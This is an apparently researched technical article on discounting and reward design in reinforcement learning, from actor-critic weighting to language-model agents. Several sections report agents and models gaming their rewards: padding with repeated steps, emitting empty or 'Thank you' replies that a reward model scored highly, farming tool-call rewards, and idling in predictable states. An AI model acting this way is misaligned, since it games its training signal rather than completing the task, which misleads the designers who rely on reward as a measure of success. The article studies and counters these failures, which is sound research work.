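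The logarithm gives a designer worried about side rewards more usable discount factors, without changing which policy is best at any of them. In the earlier example of a task worth 100 points nine steps away, finishing has the higher return in a window of discount factors that starts at 0.68. An ordinary network might fail to learn the task at discount factors just above that.

### The weight missing from actor-critic algorithms

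Many deep learning agents use an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). It makes an action more likely when the critic gives it a high value. To maximise the discounted return from the start of an episode, the adjustment for the action at step t should be proportional to

γᵗ × Q(Sₜ, Aₜ),

where Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the discounted return expected after taking action Aₜ in state Sₜ. The weight γᵗ is there because a gain at step t is worth only γᵗ times as much at the start. In practice, programmers keep the discounted Q and drop the weight. At γ = 0.99, the weight would be 0.37 at step 100 and 0.00004 at step 1,000, so an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

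Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked all eight algorithms of this kind in a popular software library. Every one left out the weight, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them pointed this out.

If the agent could choose its action separately in each state, the omission would not change which policy is best, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on when the agent gets there. In a neural network, however, improving the choice in one state can worsen it in another, and the omitted weights affect which state training favors.

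Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the error depends on the goal. If the goal is the undiscounted return, γᵗ should be 1 anyway, and the error is that the critic discounts. If the goal is the discounted return, the critic is correct and the error is the missing γᵗ weight. They tested both cases with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots, averaging 30 runs per setting.

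When Zhang and colleagues judged agents by the undiscounted return, the best discount factor for the critic was always below 1. One reason is that a discounted critic has less random variation to predict. To test whether this was the only reason, they had the critic learn from one step at a time, which reduces the variation, and a discount below 1 was still better. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next. The extra samples generally did little harm at γ = 0.99 but significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks at γ = 1, which suggests that the critic's estimates were less accurate for states it had not trained on.

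A further test replaced discounting with a fixed horizon, so that the critic predicted the plain sum of the next H rewards. The best H was usually well short of the full episode. But when the network learned the sums for every horizon up to 1,024 steps, whichever one was used, the longest was almost always among the best choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a long horizon makes the network's targets noisier and also makes it harder for the network to learn useful internal features.

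More surprisingly, ordinary PPO beat the version with the correct weight in 8 of 12 tasks, even when Zhang and colleagues scored both by discounted return. The correctly weighted version hardly learns from late steps, though the network can still learn about the robot's movements from them. To test whether this explained the gap, Zhang and colleagues built a version that used late steps only to train the network's shared layers. It improved on the correctly weighted version in all eight tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

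They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ fell below 0.05, which is 59 steps at γ = 0.95. These late rewards barely affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gives them full weight, and it did much worse than the correct version in 10 of the 12 tasks. Dropping the weight therefore helps when late steps require the same behaviour as early ones, but can do serious harm otherwise.

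### What the usual update optimises

Without the weight, the update may not be the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas prove this with an agent that must make two correct choices in a row to get a reward of 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly, the expected undiscounted return is p₁p₂. The update uses γp₂ as the slope with respect to p₁ and p₁ as the slope with respect to p₂. For any smooth function, the rate at which the first slope changes with p₂ must equal the rate at which the second changes with p₁. Here these rates are γ and 1, so no smooth function has these slopes unless γ = 1.

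Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must use the same policy in every state, as can happen when it can't tell states apart. Always choosing option A gives rewards of 1, −2 and then 100, while always choosing B gives −1, 2 and then −100. With γ = 0, the update uses only the immediate reward of each choice. A earns 2 points more than B on the first choice but 4 fewer on the second, so the agent learns B and scores −99 instead of 99. The correct weight for the second choice is zero, so with it the agent would learn A. It would also learn A without any discounting. Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 if the task is long enough.

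An October 2026 revision of their paper limits these results to the basic update. The results don't cover the complete PPO or SAC algorithms, which change that update in other ways. Researchers still don't know why methods without the weight work so well in practice.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the same update as an approximation to the undiscounted one. The starting point is an identity that holds for any γ. If V is the discounted value of a state, the expected undiscounted return is the expected value of

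V(S₀) + (1−γ)[V(S₁) + V(S₂) + …].

For an agent that collects 1 per step for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, V(S₀) is 100 and the later values add up to 90,000, so the undiscounted total is 100 + 0.01 × 90,000 = 1,000. The update accounts for how a policy change affects the value of each state, but not how it affects which states the agent visits later. An agent that finishes at once for 200 points gives up the 900 points from later states, but the update omits this loss, so the agent learns to finish.

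Nota proves that the error in the update is at most a constant times 1−γ, and uses this to justify high discount factors. But the constant grows with the number of states and the largest possible total reward, so it can be very large. In the example, the error reverses the ranking even though 1−γ is only 0.01.

### Raising γ during training

The error bound suggests starting with a low γ and raising it towards 1. Nota proves that the method then keeps the standard guarantee for the undiscounted objective, as long as the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and 1−γ shrinks at least as fast. For example, if the learning rate at update i is 1/i, the designer could set γ = 1 − 1/i, which gives 0.99 at update 100 and 0.999 at update 1,000. Under this guarantee, the slope of the objective goes to zero, but the policy may not be the best one. The proof also needs a smoothness condition that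 standard neural networks rarely meet.

Such a schedule removes any protection that a low γ gave, just as raising γ as data accumulate does. In the task worth 200 points, γ passes the crossover at update 200.

OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, was trained with a rising γ before this proof existed. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 moves at 0.133 seconds each. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 in one training run, which increased the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

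| Discount factor | Horizon 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | Start of the 2018 run |
| 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | Starting point for the test of longer horizons |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | End of the 2018 run |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | Final system, 2019 |

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the later run that beat the world champions. In a separate test, the team continued training an agent that had a 3-minute horizon, using different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to 6 to 12 minutes. The last increase in the main run, from 6 to 14 minutes, was probably unnecessary. A second system, trained from scratch with a horizon of at most 6 minutes, won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of the first.

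The agents received many small rewards during a game, for things like kills and gold. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains the high γ as a way to shift weight from these short-term gains to destroying towers and winning. A high γ also makes recurring small rewards more valuable, but OpenAI guarded against this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each agent's own. If every agent on both teams collected 1 per step, each received 0, so the teams couldn't both gain by prolonging the game to collect gold. OpenAI reported no test of a high γ without this subtraction, so its success with long horizons may not carry over to tasks where small rewards don't cancel.

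### Current practice and what benchmarks measure

The convention of training with a discount and reporting an undiscounted score seems to have changed little. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) writes that deep networks are generally much more stable with a lower γ than with γ = 1, even if the objective has no discounting, and that γ has become a parameter to set or learn. Zhao cites the 2015 Atari work for this, so it is better evidence of what practitioners believe than of how recent algorithms behave. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 2026 experiments on shaping rewards also used γ = 0.99.

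Zhao gives another reason to keep some discounting in training. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, an agent gains nothing by arriving sooner unless discounting reduces that reward's value with every step of delay.

In benchmark experiments, the best training discount is often below the evaluation discount, but its value varies. On six Atari games, the best discount for ordinary DQN was 0.99, though this was the highest value tested and the true best may be higher. Changing only the learning method lowered the best discount on the same games to 0.96. The discount that works well on a benchmark therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on how far ahead the task requires the agent to look.

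These experiments provide little evidence about side rewards because the score usually adds up the same rewards that the agent trains on. In Hopper and similar robot tasks, earning the recurring reward is the task. In many video games, the score is the only measure of success, so an agent that circles to collect points looks like a good player.

Tuning γ by such a score can select for the unwanted behaviour. In the task worth 200 points, a designer who tries 0.99 and 0.999 will see scores of 200 and 1,000 and choose 0.999, although the agent doesn't finish the task at that setting. To notice this, the designer has to record task completion separately from reward, as Knox and Stone did with their mountain-car agents.

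## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. On each turn, the model writes text, which may include a command or a call to a tool such as a search engine, and the environment returns the result. The attempt ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a turn limit. Most designers give a single reward at the end, and only for success. For example, *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on simulated household chores and science experiments that can take more than 30 turns. The last turn earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, every other turn earns 0, and γ is 1.

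If the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task, it has no side rewards to collect, so a high γ can't make looping the better choice. But the agent learns slowly. Many of these agents learn with GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes every action in the attempt more or less likely according to the result. If every attempt fails, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Designers therefore often add small rewards for intermediate steps, and these can add up to more than the reward for finishing.

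### Discounting by token or by turn

A discount factor for a language model can apply to each token or to each turn, and the same value has very different effects in the two cases. In the usual set-up, which *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes, only the last token of an attempt earns the reward. If an attempt takes 24 turns of 200 tokens each, γ = 0.99 per turn leaves the reward with 79 percent of its value when measured from the first turn, while γ = 0.99 per token leaves about 10⁻²¹ of it. At this turn length, a discount of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.99974 per token.

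Discounting per token also penalizes long messages, while discounting per turn puts no penalty on how much the model writes before it acts.

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to define an action in *GEM*, a collection of training environments: one token, one complete response, or the whole interaction. GRPO for agents usually treats the whole interaction as a single action, so there are no later steps to discount and γ is effectively 1. Liu and colleagues consider this a drawback because it removes the incentive to finish quickly.

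Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue that language models need γ = 1 per token because the correctness of a response often becomes clear only at its end. They also prove that at γ = 1 the theoretical guarantee of TRPO, the method from which PPO developed, allows no change to the policy. TRPO guarantees improvement if each update changes the policy by no more than (1−γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1. In practice, programmers choose a positive limit by hand and do without the guarantee. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to raise γ gradually towards 1 for language models, because all-or-nothing rewards make the discounted estimates unstable.

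### Fewer turns in a guessing game

Liu and colleagues tested the incentive to finish quickly on a game where the agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, with a method that allows any discount per turn.

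With lower discount factors, the number of turns fell toward log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6, which the paper gives as optimal. A perfect binary search takes at most six guesses and averages about 4.9, because some guesses hit the number early. At γ = 0.9, a win on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start of the game, and a win on the twentieth is worth 0.14.

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) tested four per-turn discount factors in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, using maths problems that allowed at most three turns. The average score on two benchmarks was 46.9 percent at γ = 0.9, 46.2 at γ = 1, and about 45 at 0.5 and 0.7. They conclude that 0.9 is best, but their figures for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run that also lacked the paper's partial rewards for failed attempts, so the comparison seems to change both the discount and the partial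 rewards. When neither run had partial rewards, discounting lowered the average from 46.2 to 45.3. An agent limited to three turns can save little time by finishing early, and none of these differences is large enough to show whether discounting helps.

### The length tax

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found that discounting did considerable harm on longer tasks. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a limit of 50 turns. Each task comes with automatic checks of the final result, such as whether an alarm has the right time. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and calls the fraction that pass the agent's progress, Φ. The reward for a turn is

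c(Φ after the turn − Φ before it), with c = 0.5,

and success adds 1 at the end. A turn that undoes earlier work gets a negative reward, and a turn that only looks something up gets zero.

An action's credit in training has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score with the scores of other attempts at the same task and is never discounted. The other compares the return from the action's turn onward with the average over all turns for the task. Ma and colleagues varied γ only in this second part. They also varied γ in GiGPO, an existing method that they trained on the same progress rewards. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

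| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

With ProCredit, removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points across the three model sizes. The smallest model's gain is close to the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.5 points at γ = 0.95. The other two gains are large even compared with standard deviations of 5.7 and 7.4 points. GiGPO also improved at those two sizes.

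Ma and colleagues explain the harm as a "length tax". If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, all later rewards are delayed by one turn, and their value at every earlier turn falls by a fraction 1−γ. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that value by 5 percent, whether or not the turn was useful.

Their example is a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. A successful agent reads the list of alarms, makes the three changes and declares the task complete. Each change passes one of three checks and earns 0.5/3, or 1/6. The return from the first turn is therefore

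(γ + γ² + γ³)/6 + γ⁴,

which is 1.5 at γ = 1 and 1.27 at γ = 0.95. If the agent spends n more turns reading before it changes anything, this return is multiplied by γⁿ.

| Extra turns before the first change | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| 28 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

An agent that makes only two of the changes and then stops has failed, but at γ = 0.95 its first turn has a return of 0.31, slightly more than the first turn of a successful attempt with 28 extra turns (33 in all). Attempts of that length are realistic, since hard tasks took the 4-billion-parameter model an average of 34 turns without discounting. The undiscounted part of the credit still favours the successful attempt, so it counteracts the discounted part.

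When every attempt at a task succeeds, the attempts have equal total scores and only the turn-level part of their credit distinguishes them. In training at γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92 to 94 percent of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, that share fell to between 5 and 16 percent.

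### Whether an extra turn is worth its cost

GEM and ProCredit appear to disagree about discounting, but their tasks differ in what an extra turn achieves. Suppose success is the only reward and an extra turn raises the chance of success from p to q. With discounting, the turn is worthwhile only if

γq > p, or q/p > 1/γ.

At γ = 0.95, an extra turn is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 5.3 percent of its current value. An agent with a 75 percent chance would need to gain almost 4 percentage points, so it would skip a check that adds 2. Ten extra turns would have to raise the chance by 67 percent of its current value. A designer who counts only completed tasks would want the agent to take any turn that raises the chance.

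In the guessing game, the agent gains nothing by making more guesses than a binary search needs, because it will find the number anyway. In AppWorld, many of the turns that discounting removed seem to have been useful. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model show what happened on tasks of different difficulty.

| Tasks | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 0.95 | Turns at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 1 |
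|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 64.8% | 21.5 | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 9.8% | 31.2 | 19.4% |

Ma and colleagues write that easy tasks lost almost nothing, which is true of the 4-billion model but not of this one.

Skipping a required step turns a success into a failure, which lowers the return at any γ above zero, so the length tax alone does not make skipping optimal. More likely, the model learned a habit of stopping early on tasks it could already do, then applied it to tasks that needed more work. One of the paper's variants supports this explanation. It discounted only groups in which every attempt had succeeded, so failures gained nothing from being short. Completion still fell by 4 to 5 points for the two larger models, and the 9-billion-parameter model's success on hard tasks dropped from 19.4 to 15.4 percent. The smallest model was unaffected.

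Other ways of reducing the number of turns have similar problems. Researchers who use GRPO often limit the number of tool calls, but *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out that a small limit can cut off attempts that need many calls. It also warns that a strong penalty on tool use early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help.

The evidence on both sides is narrow. GEM's result comes from one game and one model, and ProCredit's discount test comes from one environment. Apart from a few side comparisons, all the training experiments on discounts or step rewards described here used Qwen models with at most 35 billion parameters.

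### Paying for a subgoal once or at every step

An agent gets a progress reward when it reaches a subgoal. Giving the reward again on every later step makes it a recurring reward. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on agents that look through a series of images one at a time. For example, an agent might read the text on each image and later have to say which one contained a particular word. Each image disappears when the agent moves on, so the agent has to store what it will need. A program divides the task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has met with valid evidence.

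Let Φₜ be the share of subgoals verified after action t. If the designer rewards changes in Φ, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and an attempt of T actions receives Φ_T − Φ₀ in total. If the designer instead rewards the current level of Φ after each action, the total is Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_T. If a subgoal makes up a share w of the task and the agent reaches it at action t and keeps it, the subgoal adds w to the total under the first method and w(T−t+1) under the second. With ten equal subgoals and 32 actions, a subgoal reached at action 5 adds 0.1 under the first method and 2.8 under the second. The final answer, given at action 32, adds 0.1 under either method.

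Recurring rewards can therefore favour an agent that never answers. Chen and colleagues compare an agent that meets nine of the ten subgoals immediately and then waits with one that makes steady progress and answers correctly at the end. Over 32 actions, the first receives 28.8 and the second 16.5. With one-time rewards, they receive 0.9 and 1. The first agent's recurring total is higher partly because it makes progress sooner, but there is still an incentive to wait if answering ends the attempt. For example, an agent that has met nine subgoals by action 20 could answer at action 21 and receive 1, or wait for the remaining 12 actions and receive 10.8.

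Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each type of progress reward and tested it on 500 tasks. The model completed 25.8 percent of them when trained with the one-time reward and 22.6 percent when trained with the recurring reward, a difference of 3.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). On a separate set of 200 tasks, the figures were 15.5 and 12.0 percent. With no progress reward, the model completed 23.8 percent of the 500 tasks, only six more tasks than with the recurring reward.

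The experiment directly compares recurring and one-time rewards, but it provides little evidence about γ because its training method doesn't add up later rewards. The method weights each action by that action's own reward and by how that reward compares with those of similar actions. When half the subgoals are complete, an idle action gets a weight of zero under one-time rewards and at least 0.25 under recurring rewards, so training with recurring rewards makes idling more likely even without counting later rewards. A method that summed later rewards might show a larger difference. The paper doesn't report whether the models trained with recurring rewards waited more.

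A one-time reward for each subgoal has two further advantages. First, an agent can't increase its total reward by losing a subgoal and regaining it, because the loss cancels the gain. Chen and colleagues prove that any progress reward that cancels out over every loop must be a difference h(after) − h(before) for some function h, a result close to the one behind potential-based shaping. Second, mistakes in checking don't accumulate. If the program wrongly counts a subgoal worth 0.1 as complete throughout 32 actions, the total is off by 0.1 with a one-time reward and by 3.2 with a recurring reward.

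An unfinished attempt can still earn a lot. Its progress reward is at most

1 − w_answer/W,

where w_answer is the weight of the final answer and W is the total weight of all subgoals. With ten equal subgoals the limit is 0.9, compared with 1 for a completed task. An average return of 0.95 therefore guarantees only that the agent completes half its tasks, and an average of 0.9 guarantees nothing. ProCredit leaves a wider margin. A failed attempt scores at most 0.5 and a successful one 1.5, and the gap is at least 1 for any value of c.

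ProCredit's other comparisons indicate that the timing of progress rewards matters too. Adding the final progress to each attempt's total score, without crediting the turns that produced it, gave no consistent gain over GRPO. Crediting progress to each turn raised completion from 66.3 to 71.5 percent for the smallest model. For the largest, it performed about as well as the best method without progress rewards (78.7 and 78.5 percent, respectively).

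### Step rewards that lead to repetition

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a language model learned to repeat unnecessary steps when trained with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. Each repeated step added to the total reward. Even with a length penalty, repetitive solutions could still score higher than correct ones. The paper's remedies include capping high step scores and replacing each step's score with the difference between it and the next step's score. With the second remedy, the sum of rewards from any step onward equals that step's original score plus the reward for a correct answer. Later step scores therefore don't affect the sum, while the reward for a correct answer remains undiscounted (γ = 1).

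In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to summing the step scores. They instead defined a solution's value as its lowest step score. If ten steps each score 0.5, their sum is 5 and their minimum is 0.5. An eleventh step with the same score raises the sum to 5.5 but leaves the minimum unchanged, so padding the solution doesn't increase its value at any γ.

In experiments on maths problems, training with the sum collapsed at update 25. The models wrote steps that only discussed the problem, which scored well, instead of attempting a solution, where they might make mistakes. By update 80, the average benchmark score was around 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. Training with the minimum stayed stable for 200 updates and reached 49.3 percent.

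However, using the minimum only delayed the exploitation. At about update 270, models trained on process rewards alone began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, which the reward model scored highly. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems mostly prevented this and raised the average to 53.3 percent, but training with the sum still failed. In a separate run, the checker accepted some long and very repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates, so the final reward can also reinforce repetition. These models wrote a single response without using tools, so the results may not fully apply to agents.

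For agents, the repeated step is often a tool call. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports that models exploited dense rewards for tool use and produced inefficient, low-quality attempts. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a reward of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, but limits the total tool-call reward to 1 to prevent meaningless calls. Success earns 1 and failure −1. Without the limit, an agent that fails after 21 turns with valid calls would get 1.1, while an agent that succeeds without any calls would get 1. With the limit, a failed attempt gets at most 0 from these two rewards.

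Another approach uses only penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises running the same command for the third time in a row, commands that do nothing, and any turn before the last that contains no action. These rules never add reward, so an agent can't gain reward from them by repeating actions. But if the penalties become large compared with the reward for success, the agent may learn to give up early.

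### When a small bounded reward still takes over

Limiting the total of a progress reward doesn't always make it safe. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The reward at turn t was 0.1(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the prediction's accuracy from 0 to 1. The extra reward could total at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing a task earned 10, so it should hardly have mattered.

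Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In simulated household chores, Qwen3 models of three sizes ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 turns and completing no tasks. They had reached familiar situations in which nothing unexpected happened. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in theories of the mind, the question of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

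The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, with prediction rewards totalling 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller gives exactly the same results. So when every attempt in a group fails, a tiny reward has as much influence as success has in other groups. Wang confirmed this by varying the size of the reward tenfold, and training collapsed every time. The software also normalised individual turns instead of whole attempts, so gains and losses that cancel over an attempt did not cancel in the update.

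When Wang removed only the division, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 51.6 percent of tasks. Without the prediction reward it completed 52.6 percent, so the reward did not improve completion. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse, but completion reached only 39.6 percent. Once a model had collapsed, neither removing the reward nor removing the division restored its performance. Wang ran most settings only once, with a quarter of the usual training budget, but the collapse occurred at every model size and also in a simulated online shop.

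ProCredit also divides total scores by the standard deviation, which lets it learn from groups in which every attempt fails. For its smallest model, about 55 percent of these groups contained differences in progress. Ma and colleagues argue that their reward is safer because an agent can earn it only by changing the environment so that more checks pass, whereas Wang's agents could raise their own prediction scores without getting closer to success. This explanation fits both sets of results, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of reward.

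### Turn limits and agents without a fixed end

A turn limit keeps the undiscounted return finite, but a recurring reward can still add up to more than the reward for success. To prevent this, success has to be worth more than the recurring reward times the number of turns, so a designer who raises the limit to allow longer tasks would need to reduce every recurring reward in proportion. One-time progress rewards need no such adjustment because their total depends on how much of the task is complete. In ProCredit, a failed attempt earns at most 0.5 whether the limit is 50 turns or 5,000.

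The turn limit also gives an undiscounted agent a reason to finish, since an agent that keeps postponing the task will run out of turns. Without a limit, an agent with γ = 1 loses nothing by delaying unless it delays forever, as in Hutter's example of an agent that never claims its reward. The designer then needs a small penalty per turn or a discount factor slightly below 1, and both again reduce the return from longer solutions. At γ = 0.999 per turn, one extra turn reduces the value of the task reward by 0.1 percent, and a thousand extra turns reduce it by 63 percent.

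One-time progress rewards would still be bounded in such a run. If progress starts at zero, their discounted sum is

(1−γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …),

which can't exceed 1 because Φ never does. This is the earlier method of multiplying a recurring reward by 1−γ, applied to the level of progress.

A permanent agent would more likely receive one task after another, with progress resetting to zero at the start of each. If the reset is counted as lost progress, the agent loses all the reward it earned for progress on the previous task. If it isn't, the agent can earn progress rewards again on every new task, which is what the designer wants as long as the tasks are real. But an agent that can reopen a finished task, or undo its work while the checks are not running, could collect the same progress reward repeatedly. None of the agents described here faced this situation, because their attempts ended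 after a fixed number of turns or actions, at most 50 in the papers that state the limit.
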